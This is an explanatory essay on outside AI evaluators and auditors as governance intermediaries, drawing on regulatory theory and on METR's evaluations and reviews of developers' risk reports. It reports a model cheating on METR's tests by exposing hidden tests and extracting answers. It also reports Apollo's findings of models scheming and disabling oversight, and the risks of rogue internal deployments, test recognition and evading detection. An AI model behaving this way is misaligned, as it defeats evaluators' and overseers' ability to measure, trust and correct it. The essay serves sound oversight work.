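# Third-party AI evaluators and auditors as governance intermediaries

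## Who the outside evaluators are and what they do

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations outside the companies that build advanced AI. They test those companies' models, or review the companies' evidence about how dangerous the models are, and report what they find. "Developer" here means a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable ("frontier") models. Most evaluators focus on severe harms: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. Governments, customers and the public rely on the findings because they can seldom examine models or developers' internal records themselves.

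The field is small. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, described it as "relatively nascent" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported a race in the United States to become the trusted evaluators, while the White House preferred to let the industry police itself. New laws will soon require outside audits, so who does this work and how is now a practical matter.

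### Kinds of assessment

Other industries sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. For example, OpenAI judged its own models by its own rules in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards. In a second-party assessment, the buyer or someone acting for the buyer examines the product, as when a consultancy tries out a chatbot for a bank before the bank signs a contract. A third-party assessment is done by someone who neither makes the product nor plans to use it.

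The distinction between first-party and third-party assessment can be unclear. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as one use of third parties, in which outside specialists add skills or working hours to the developer's own testing team. For example, a biologist who designs a test at the developer's request works outside the company but is doing part of a first-party assessment.

Outsiders do four different things, which people often run together under the word "audit".

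| Activity | What goes in | What comes out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Access to the model, a set of tasks, computing time | Measurements of what the model can do or tends to do | Common before major releases |
| Reviewing a risk report | The developer's written case, often with its confidential parts | A judgement on whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | Several published, mostly on Anthropic's reports |
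| Auditing against a standard | A stated standard, and the records, systems and staff to compare with it | A signed conclusion on whether claims or practices meet the standard | Pilots and first standards |
| Certifying | An audit or test result, and the rules of a certification scheme | A certificate that others can rely on without seeing the evidence | No established scheme for severe risks from frontier models |

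Testing and reviewing call for different skills. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and doubts that one organisation should do both. He expects the developer itself to produce most of the facts that bear on risk, so whoever weighs the whole case will work several steps away from any single test. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, nevertheless does both.

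Reviews vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers can also disagree with the developer. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) responded in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion, though the risk itself could still have been very low.

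A reviewer can judge whether a case would persuade an expert, but an auditor needs a written standard, set in advance, to check a company's practices against. Certification reduces the result to a pass or a fail. Accredited bodies already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate covers how a company organises its work, not how dangerous a particular model is.

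### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, shows how a test before release runs.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the published text (METR, 2026). METR accepts no compensation for such work.

OpenAI then gave METR access through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. METR could use the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. OpenAI added a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR (2026) says that, to protect confidentiality, it gives each unreleased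 model an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes.

METR's main test used its suite of software tasks to measure a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The measurement failed because Sol cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case Sol's interim submissions included code that exposed a hidden set of tests, and in another Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software.

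The result therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't treat any of these estimates as a robust measurement.

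METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR had no better measurement and disclosed that its evaluation rested in good part on OpenAI's own numbers, but this reliance limits how far the evaluation can count as an independent check.

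OpenAI then reviewed the draft, under an informal understanding with METR that it would look only for confidential material. METR reports that the review did not change the draft's conclusions or tone. After a similar review of METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the material removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about Sol's risks that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

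METR published its conclusion on 26 June 2026. R&D World reported that on the same day OpenAI opened the model to a group of "trusted partners". In its 9 July system card, OpenAI stated that Sol did not reach even the "High" level for self-improvement. This is a stronger claim than METR's conclusion supports, because "High" sits below "Critical" in OpenAI's scheme.

Anthropic's arrangements with METR have varied by model. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR had ten business days of API access under an unpaid agreement and ran five tasks (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released a few weeks earlier, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented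 these with its own tests (METR, 2026).

How a developer cites such work also affects how readers understand it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions testing by METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence reports the model's strong results on Anthropic's alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend. METR had stated that its summary did not assess alignment and that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both documents are accurate, but someone who read only the launch page could easily take METR's involvement for a broader endorsement than METR gave.

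### The organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team published its work on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and METR's *Updates* record its spin-off into a separate nonprofit that December. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations up to September 2026. Developers cooperated in twelve of them; the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their developers' involvement. METR also does work other than testing models. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee, and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Donations fund METR. It prototyped the idea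 behind many developers' safety frameworks, so it sometimes assesses companies under a type of policy it helped invent.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in testing AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers or users do not share. In its best-known tests, from 2024, Apollo gave six models a goal and placed them in settings where deceiving people or disabling oversight would serve that goal. Five of the six schemed in at least one setting. These tests show what models do in constructed situations, not how often they scheme in ordinary use.

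Two government bodies do similar technical work. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and has evaluated DeepSeek's models. Both are outside the developers, but unlike private evaluators, they are part of the state. Government and private evaluators also work together. METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

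Some outside evaluators are commercial firms. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's evaluators have included the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

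The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that aims to make outside auditing of frontier developers effective and universal. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, wants auditors to use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with standards. Apart from some pilot projects, AVERI is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI*. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage considers AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a far more detailed "gold standard" to follow.

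Testers and reviewers already operate, but full auditors are still a proposal. A full auditor would sign a conclusion against a detailed and accepted standard, and an overseer would check the auditor's work. Brundage would like the overseer to be modelled on the American body that inspects financial auditors, with power to impose fines and withdraw accreditation.

Some evaluators doubt that auditing should come first. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes for herself, argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would rather have outsiders produce evidence, as scientists do, until there is enough shared understanding to write standards. Her objection seems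 strongest against auditing a claim such as "the risk is low". It has less force against auditing whether a developer ran the monitoring it promised, which is a question of fact.

### Why published documents are not enough

People need intermediaries to read system cards and risk reports partly because the public versions leave a lot out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for the omissions: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

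An evaluator's published report can leave out much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the Risk Report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

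Even with full publication, most readers would need help interpreting the evidence. For example, a single scoring decision moved the estimate for Sol from 11 hours to more than 270. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Cotra points out that good scores are also hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the model to game the benchmark.

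An evaluator who sees private evidence and publishes only a conclusion keeps the evidence confidential, but readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the developer. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though he says he means nothing negative by it. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell demanding evaluators from overly friendly ones. Outside judgement is most useful where the evidence is most secret, but that is also where readers are least able to check it.

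### Models at work before release

Another weakness of testing just before release is that developers' own staff are already using the model by then. METR (2026) dated its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and published them when the model was released on 9 November. Anthropic therefore had a version capable enough to evaluate at least 47 days before its release.

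Some of the most serious risks arise in that period. An AI agent working inside a developer may have access to the code and computers that produce the next model, and it can do harm without any public launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes internal agents doing significant engineering work. It also summarises METR's Frontier Risk Report, which found that such agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

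An evaluator with only API access to one model can learn little about the risk from misalignment, because that risk depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. METR has said that if Sol's successors misbehave less in tests, they may be better behaved or may have learned to evade detection, and that only deep access to the developer's internal systems could show which. METR therefore considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising for misalignment than tests tied to each launch. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Tests at release are still useful for dangers that begin with public access, such as a stranger asking a model for help with a pathogen.

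## What makes an evaluator a governance intermediary

Political scientists use the term "regulatory intermediary" for a body that helps put someone's rules into effect. The term is narrower than "intermediary" alone. A journalist who reviews a chatbot stands between its developer and the public, but few people would call the review a form of governance.

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) models regulation as a chain, R→I→T, in which a regulator (R) adopts a rule, an intermediary (I) helps to explain, monitor or enforce it, and a target (T) changes its behaviour. This "RIT model" adds the intermediary to the usual two-party picture of regulator and target. Anyone who works with a regulator, even indirectly, to influence the target counts as an intermediary.

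This definition is broad. The regulator can be a private body, such as Fairtrade International, which writes standards for producers and contracts with the certifier FLOCERT to check compliance. The intermediary can also work without a contract, as when a regulator that cannot monitor companies itself adopts a rule because it expects campaigning groups to watch for breaches. But Abbott and Levi-Faur leave out banks, brokers and matchmakers that work outside any regulation. Whether an AI evaluator qualifies therefore depends on who, if anyone, acts as the regulator.

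### Competence, independence and legitimacy

Regulators bring in intermediaries to supply something that they lack or could provide only at greater cost. Abbott and Levi-Faur name four such capacities:

- Operational capacity is the means to do the work, such as staff, tools and contact with the target.
- Expertise is specialised knowledge of the rules and of how targets behave.
- Independence from the target makes monitoring credible. Independence from the regulator also matters, for example when the intermediary has to judge whether a rule works.
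- Legitimacy is acceptance by targets, the public or other audiences, who may trust the intermediary's judgement more than the regulator's.

An AI evaluator's expertise and operational capacity are hard to separate. A biologist who can design a good test of a model's knowledge of pathogens can do little without access to the model, computing time and people to score the answers. Expertise and capacity together make up competence, which is one of three criteria for judging whether an evaluator can do an intermediary's job. The other two are independence and legitimacy.

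The criteria affect one another. Abbott and Levi-Faur treat expertise and independence as sources of legitimacy, so an evaluator that loses either will probably lose some legitimacy too. All three also vary by degree and setting. An evaluator can be good at measuring software skills but poor at judging biological risk, and one that is formally independent may still depend on the target to pay or select it. Access is a particular difficulty because regulators often choose an intermediary that can reach the target more easily than they can, whereas an AI evaluator usually has only the access the developer decides to give.

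### How a target can capture a regulator through an intermediary

In the RIT model, capture means that one party dominates another and so limits the other's freedom to do its regulatory job. In the familiar case, an industry dominates its regulator directly, but it can also do so through an intermediary.

Suppose a state wants an audit standard for frontier developers and asks evaluators to recommend one. The evaluators know that developers will decide who gets work next year, so they recommend a standard that is easy to meet. The state adopts it because it lacks the expertise to easily see what is missing. The developers have shaped the rule without lobbying the state. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) treats the target's influence on the intermediary and the intermediary's influence on the regulator as separate forms of capture.

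A target can also weaken the checking without changing the rule. If it chooses and pays its examiner, it can threaten to hire a different one, and where several examiners compete, it needs only one lenient examiner. Professional reputation, compulsory rotation and accreditation reduce this risk. Intermediaries can also make capture harder, because a target that faces both a regulator and an intermediary, each watching the other, has to win over both. This is one reason Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, in *Enriching the RIT framework*, stress how, and by whom, intermediaries are selected.

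Intermediaries also have their own interests. Abbott and Levi-Faur note that inspection firms prefer "desk audits" of documents to more expensive field visits, and press regulators for rules that suit them. An AI auditor could have the same preference, since confirming that a developer has a policy for monitoring its internal agents costs less than finding out whether the monitoring catches anything. AVERI, which helped write the first standard for evaluators, doesn't aim to sell audits, so it has less reason than most to push for rules that favor document checks. Commercial firms that join later drafting rounds will have more reason to push for such rules.

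### Delegation and orchestration

An intermediary can work under someone's authority or as a volunteer. In delegation, a principal gives an agent authority to act on its behalf and can revoke it. The principal pays the agent, watches its work and punishes it for slacking. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) contrasts delegation with orchestration, in which an orchestrator enlists an intermediary that takes part by choice because the two share a goal.

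An orchestrator looks for an organisation that already has similar goals, then supports it with resources, guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. It can gain some influence by attaching conditions to this support, but it cannot force the organisation to change its mind.

The two arrangements tend to fail in different ways. A principal picks an agent for its abilities and risks getting one that doesn't share its aims. Many of the private firms that took over municipal water supplies from the 1980s, for example, persistently underinvested in maintenance. An orchestrator, which picks an intermediary for its aims, may instead get one that cannot do the job. Foreign donors in post-war Kosovo supported multi-ethnic groups that sincerely wanted reconciliation but had little standing with any side. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the Kosovo case, because METR wanted a sound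 measurement but its tasks could not produce one.

Direct regulation and self-regulation complete the picture.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule or goal | Who checks | Rule-maker's hold over the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | The state | The state's own staff | It employs and instructs them |
| Delegation | A principal, often the state | An agent with authority from the principal | It can withdraw the authority |
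| Orchestration | An orchestrator, in line with a goal the intermediary shares | A willing outside organisation | It can make its support conditional |
| Self-regulation | The companies, alone or through an association | The companies, or an outsider they engage | Whatever their agreement provides |

An outside examiner can appear in three of these rows, including the last. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, an industry association sets rules for its own members. Abbott and Levi-Faur point out that such a body may still use independent monitors. The involvement of an outside examiner therefore does not show that a system has moved beyond self-regulation.

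In practice, delegation and orchestration differ in degree, partly depending on how many agents are available. A principal that cannot replace an agent cannot credibly threaten it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of weapons makers, whose contracts governments rarely cancel despite delays and cost overruns. Very few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so a government that formally delegates this work may still have to rely on persuasion to influence the evaluator.

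Tighter control over an intermediary is not always better. Countries accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if no single state appears to direct them. Abbott and Snidal, in *The Spectrum of International Institutions*, call the trade-off between an intermediary's competence and a governor's control over it the "Governor's Dilemma". A state that dictated METR's methods would gain control but probably make METR less worth consulting.

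### Gatekeepers

Securities law has a related but more powerful figure, the gatekeeper, a private party who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation (Kraakman, 1986). For example, a listed American company needs an accountant's sign-off before it releases its annual report, so an accountant who refuses can hold up a fraud. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* asked when the law should hold people like this accountant liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from but might have prevented.

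Reputation is the usual explanation for why a gatekeeper would refuse a paying client. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) draws on the legal scholars Kraakman and John Coffee to set out the argument that an auditor with many clients has built up trust worth more than it could gain by covering for any one of them. Critics answer that reputation is not enough when outsiders cannot see the gatekeeper's failures, or when one client's fees matter more to the gatekeeper than its reputation. Both problems seem likely with frontier AI. There are only a handful of leading developers, so each is a large part of an evaluator's work. If the harms an evaluator tests for are rare, a careless evaluation may never come to light.

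Langenbucher writes mainly about firms that check compliance with AI laws, in areas such as hiring and healthcare, and divides them into three groups. Established auditors and law firms already have reputations. Specialist newcomers know the technology but have little reputation to lose, so issuing overly positive certificates is a rational business strategy for them. "Designated" gatekeepers, such as the notified bodies that assess products under the EU's AI Act, get their role from an AI law.

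Some scholars of financial markets favour strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays for harm even if it was not careless. Langenbucher argues against copying this for AI because AI researchers, unlike accountants, lack settled principles and still disagree about what "fairness" or "explainability" means. The public may also assume that a narrow certificate covers far more than it does. Strict liability would therefore expose gatekeepers to lawsuits they could not reasonably defend, and they would protect themselves with excessive checking. She would rather have them disclose their methods and standards in aggregate, issue compact certificates for individual clients, and follow accreditation and independence rules. Her objection to strict liability seems at least as strong for tests of severe risk, where the methods are even less settled.

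A gatekeeper is defined by its power to block, and a regulatory intermediary by its link to a regulator. One body can be both, but METR is not a gatekeeper for the models it evaluates before release. OpenAI opened Sol to trusted partners on the day METR published its conclusion, and no law required OpenAI to wait for METR's approval. METR can refuse to take part or criticise a developer publicly, which may embarrass the developer but doesn't stop it.

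### Three cases

**A government institute tests models itself.** If the government has binding rules for developers and uses the results to enforce them, this is direct regulation, because the tester belongs to the regulator. The institute can still count as an intermediary in a loose sense, since Abbott and colleagues describe government bureaucracies as "internal" third parties. The roles change if there is no binding rule and developers choose which models to share and write the thresholds the institute tests against. The institute is then a public body helping to apply a private rule, which the RIT model also allows, because a state can be an intermediary.

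An auditor required by statute is the clearest example of a governance intermediary. New York City's Local Law 144, one of Langenbucher's examples, requires independent bias audits of hiring algorithms. The city is the regulator, the auditor is the intermediary, and the businesses covered by the law are the targets. Under the audit requirement in Illinois law, frontier developers will be the targets. But a legal duty to have an audit does not by itself give the state control of the auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body can disqualify a lax one, the state has created demand for audits without the control a principal normally has when it delegates. A statutory auditor is also a gatekeeper only if the company cannot go ahead without its signature.

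**METR evaluates a model under a voluntary agreement.** METR looks like an intermediary here, but it is unclear who the regulator is. In the Sol evaluation, OpenAI wrote the safety framework, agreed to the evaluation and controlled the access. There are at least four candidates for the regulator:

- *OpenAI.* It made the rule that METR applied, but it was also the target.
- *Governments.* They encouraged developers to write safety frameworks, but METR was not testing Sol on a government's behalf.
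- *The public.* It was supposed to benefit, and public criticism can put pressure on a company. But it had adopted no rule.
- *METR.* It helped to invent this type of safety framework and publishes advice on how to assess risk. It therefore has some of a rule-maker's influence, but no authority over OpenAI.

In METR's evaluation of OpenAI, the regulator is best seen as OpenAI itself, which was also the target. This removes much of the protection that a three-party system offers. The regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model distinguishes between an intermediary dominated by the regulator and one dominated by the target, but that distinction disappears when one company fills both roles. There is also no separate regulator to notice if the intermediary has become too lenient. If OpenAI had ended the work early, METR could not have appealed to anyone with power over OpenAI.

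METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen are closer to independent research. The Chinese developers took no part, so they had no such influence over METR, and METR was not applying a regulator's rule.

### What companies pledged in Seoul and Paris

Governments have tried to promote voluntary testing at international summits. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

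The promises about outsiders in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) are much weaker. Risk assessments should consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent third-party evaluators or the company's home government. Companies should also share details that they cannot publish with trusted actors, again "as appropriate". They must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, but a company could apparently meet this requirement by stating that it involves no outsiders.

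In the regulator-intermediary-target (RIT) model, the companies that made the Seoul commitments are both rule-makers and targets, and using an intermediary is optional. Governments brought the companies together and endorsed the result, and the companies were to take their home governments' input on thresholds where appropriate. This is best described as self-regulation with government sponsorship. It would become orchestration if governments also enlisted and supported the evaluators. The sponsorship still had some effect on the rules because, according to the UK government, companies without a safety framework were now to publish one.

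In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, states and companies jointly commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. They also promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The text thus describes a full chain of regulator, intermediary and target. It also names competence and independence, and "credible" comes close to legitimacy.

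But the developers' own promises are more cautious. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under existing arrangements, the developer generally decides which evaluators to admit and what to show them, so this clause lets developers carry on as they are, even though the shared clause points towards statutory auditing. Because the declaration sets up no procedure for choosing an evaluator or acting on a bad result, the developers' clause better predicts what will happen soon.

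The list of signatories is also incomplete. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French group CeSIA thought the declaration had little force. Google and Meta had joined the Seoul commitments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and still allows others to join. The Dutch copy, from the following day, lists nine states, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies, as it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

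In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Mandatory testing would make clear who the regulator is, and states could then test models themselves or delegate the work.

### Can there be an intermediary without a regulator?

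A sceptic could argue that voluntary evaluators are not regulatory intermediaries at all:

1. A regulatory intermediary works in conjunction with a regulator to change a target's behaviour.
2. A regulator is someone other than the target, with the authority and ability to make rules for it.
3. In a voluntary evaluation, only the developer has made the rule that the evaluator applies.
4. The evaluator therefore has no regulator to work with, and is not a regulatory intermediary.

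The opening premise is simply the definition in the RIT model. Dropping it would bring back the journalist who reviews chatbots.

The requirement that regulator and target be different is easier to dispute. Abbott and Levi-Faur accept that the two can overlap, as when an industry association regulates its members. But an association has interests separate from those of any single member. A company regulating itself has no such separation and can rewrite its safety framework when the framework becomes inconvenient, so the sceptic's premise seems right for a single company.

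It is fair to say that only the developer made the rule in the Sol evaluation, but this is less accurate where a developer has also promised other parties, not necessarily governments, to follow certain principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American nonprofit. An evaluator who checked a developer against such a text would be applying someone else's rule, though a soft one.

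The main reply to the sceptic is that a regulator doesn't need the power to command. Abbott and Levi-Faur generalised the RIT model from orchestration, in which the intermediary participates voluntarily. They also allow for tacit relationships. AAPSS (2017), the American academy that published their article, describes the model as covering far more than state agencies. On this view, a government that encourages safety frameworks and supports the organisations that test against them is already governing through those organisations.

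This reply defeats any version of the argument that rests on the lack of legal force, but it doesn't show that every voluntary evaluator has an orchestrator. Orchestration requires a separate party that has its own goal and that enlists and supports the intermediary. A summit text that mentions third-party evaluators as one possible source of evidence gives them only slight endorsement. METR's partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and its technical assistance to the European AI Office are better candidates for orchestration, because in each case a public body has engaged METR.

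It therefore makes more sense to classify engagements than organisations. METR can be a regulatory intermediary when it assists the European AI Office, an outside examiner within a company's self-regulation when it tests Sol, and an independent researcher when it tests DeepSeek. In practice, these roles differ in who receives a bad result and what they can do about it. In the Sol evaluation, METR would have reported a finding of serious danger to OpenAI, the only party that could have stopped the release. METR's readers would have learned of the finding only if OpenAI permitted publication.

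Abbott and colleagues warn that orchestration through an incapable intermediary can become "whitewashing", a show of governance where there is effectively none. They also argue that weak orchestration should be compared with no governance at all, unless delegation is a real alternative. By that standard, voluntary evaluation has been worth having even when its measurements failed, because METR disclosed the failure and readers learned something they would not otherwise have known. The standard rises as states pass laws that require outside audits, because outsiders can then gain access without a developer's invitation.

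## Competence: what evaluators can and cannot establish

A legal right to examine a developer is of little use to an evaluator that cannot find out what matters. Competence has four parts. An evaluator must be skilled at designing tests, weighing evidence and noticing what is missing. Its methods must measure what it wants to know. Its operations must protect confidential material and stop dangerous tests from harming outsiders. Finally, it must be able to state how much confidence a result supports.

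An evaluator can have some of these without the others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had skilled staff and access to the model, but its method failed, and METR told readers so. An evaluator that published only the 11-hour estimate would have been less competent than METR, although it would have looked more competent.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common scale for stating how much confidence an audit supports. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels depend on how much of the company the auditor examines and how much the auditor takes on trust. The authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, so the scale comes partly from organisations that would do such audits or promote them.

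- AAL-1 matches the best practice of January 2026. The auditor sees mainly what the company supplies about a particular system, trusts that this information is accurate, and can draw conclusions about that system's properties. METR's evaluation of Sol, which leaned on OpenAI's benchmark scores, seems to fit here.
- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. It can say something about risks across the company, including those from models that only staff use. METR's work inside Anthropic in October 2026 had roughly this kind of access, though it covered a single risk.
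- At AAL-3 the auditor examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, and takes few assumptions for granted. Its conclusions are firmer, but a company that set out to deceive it might still succeed.
- At AAL-4 the auditor no longer has to trust the company's honesty. It can rule out any deception large enough to matter to the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

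Their wider proposal addresses two of the obstacles. Some information is too sensitive to hand over, so auditors may need new tools, such as an AI system that analyses the material and passes on only a summary. A sound conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes, so auditors would have to combine periodic visits with continuous monitoring.

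It is also very hard to know whether a company's records are complete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained another serious incident. Anthropic had searched its own records in good faith and still missed some. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nothing was missing from such records.

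### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best public record of what an outside reviewer can establish. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed every time that the risk was low or very low.

| Published | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | Redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal critique, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed; evidence rigorous enough overall |
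| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible | Unredacted report and other internal material | Agreed; several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development was very low | Non-public material, some of it from an earlier review | Agreed; report inadequate to establish it |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low | The internal risk report only | Agreed as a best guess; report far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
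| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research and development was low | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Agreed; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

In October 2025, Anthropic defined sabotage as autonomous, misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, including leaks that damage the developer and skewed decisions inside major governments. For each of sixteen claims, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) separately assessed whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed.

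METR agreed or mostly agreed with all sixteen. Its main reservation was about the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might still do simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious, but considered this unlikely and not a significant sabotage risk. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because the exchange had led Anthropic to deal with some of them.

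METR finished its next review in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already public. It used its own measurements of the model as well as Anthropic's material. Its main disagreement was over the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaves as intended. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more.

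METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer working before release cannot have it. It is also of little use for judging harms that are rare or slow to appear.

METR's next review, in May 2026, criticised Anthropic's case more sharply. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it.

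METR agreed with the original report's conclusion because of its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

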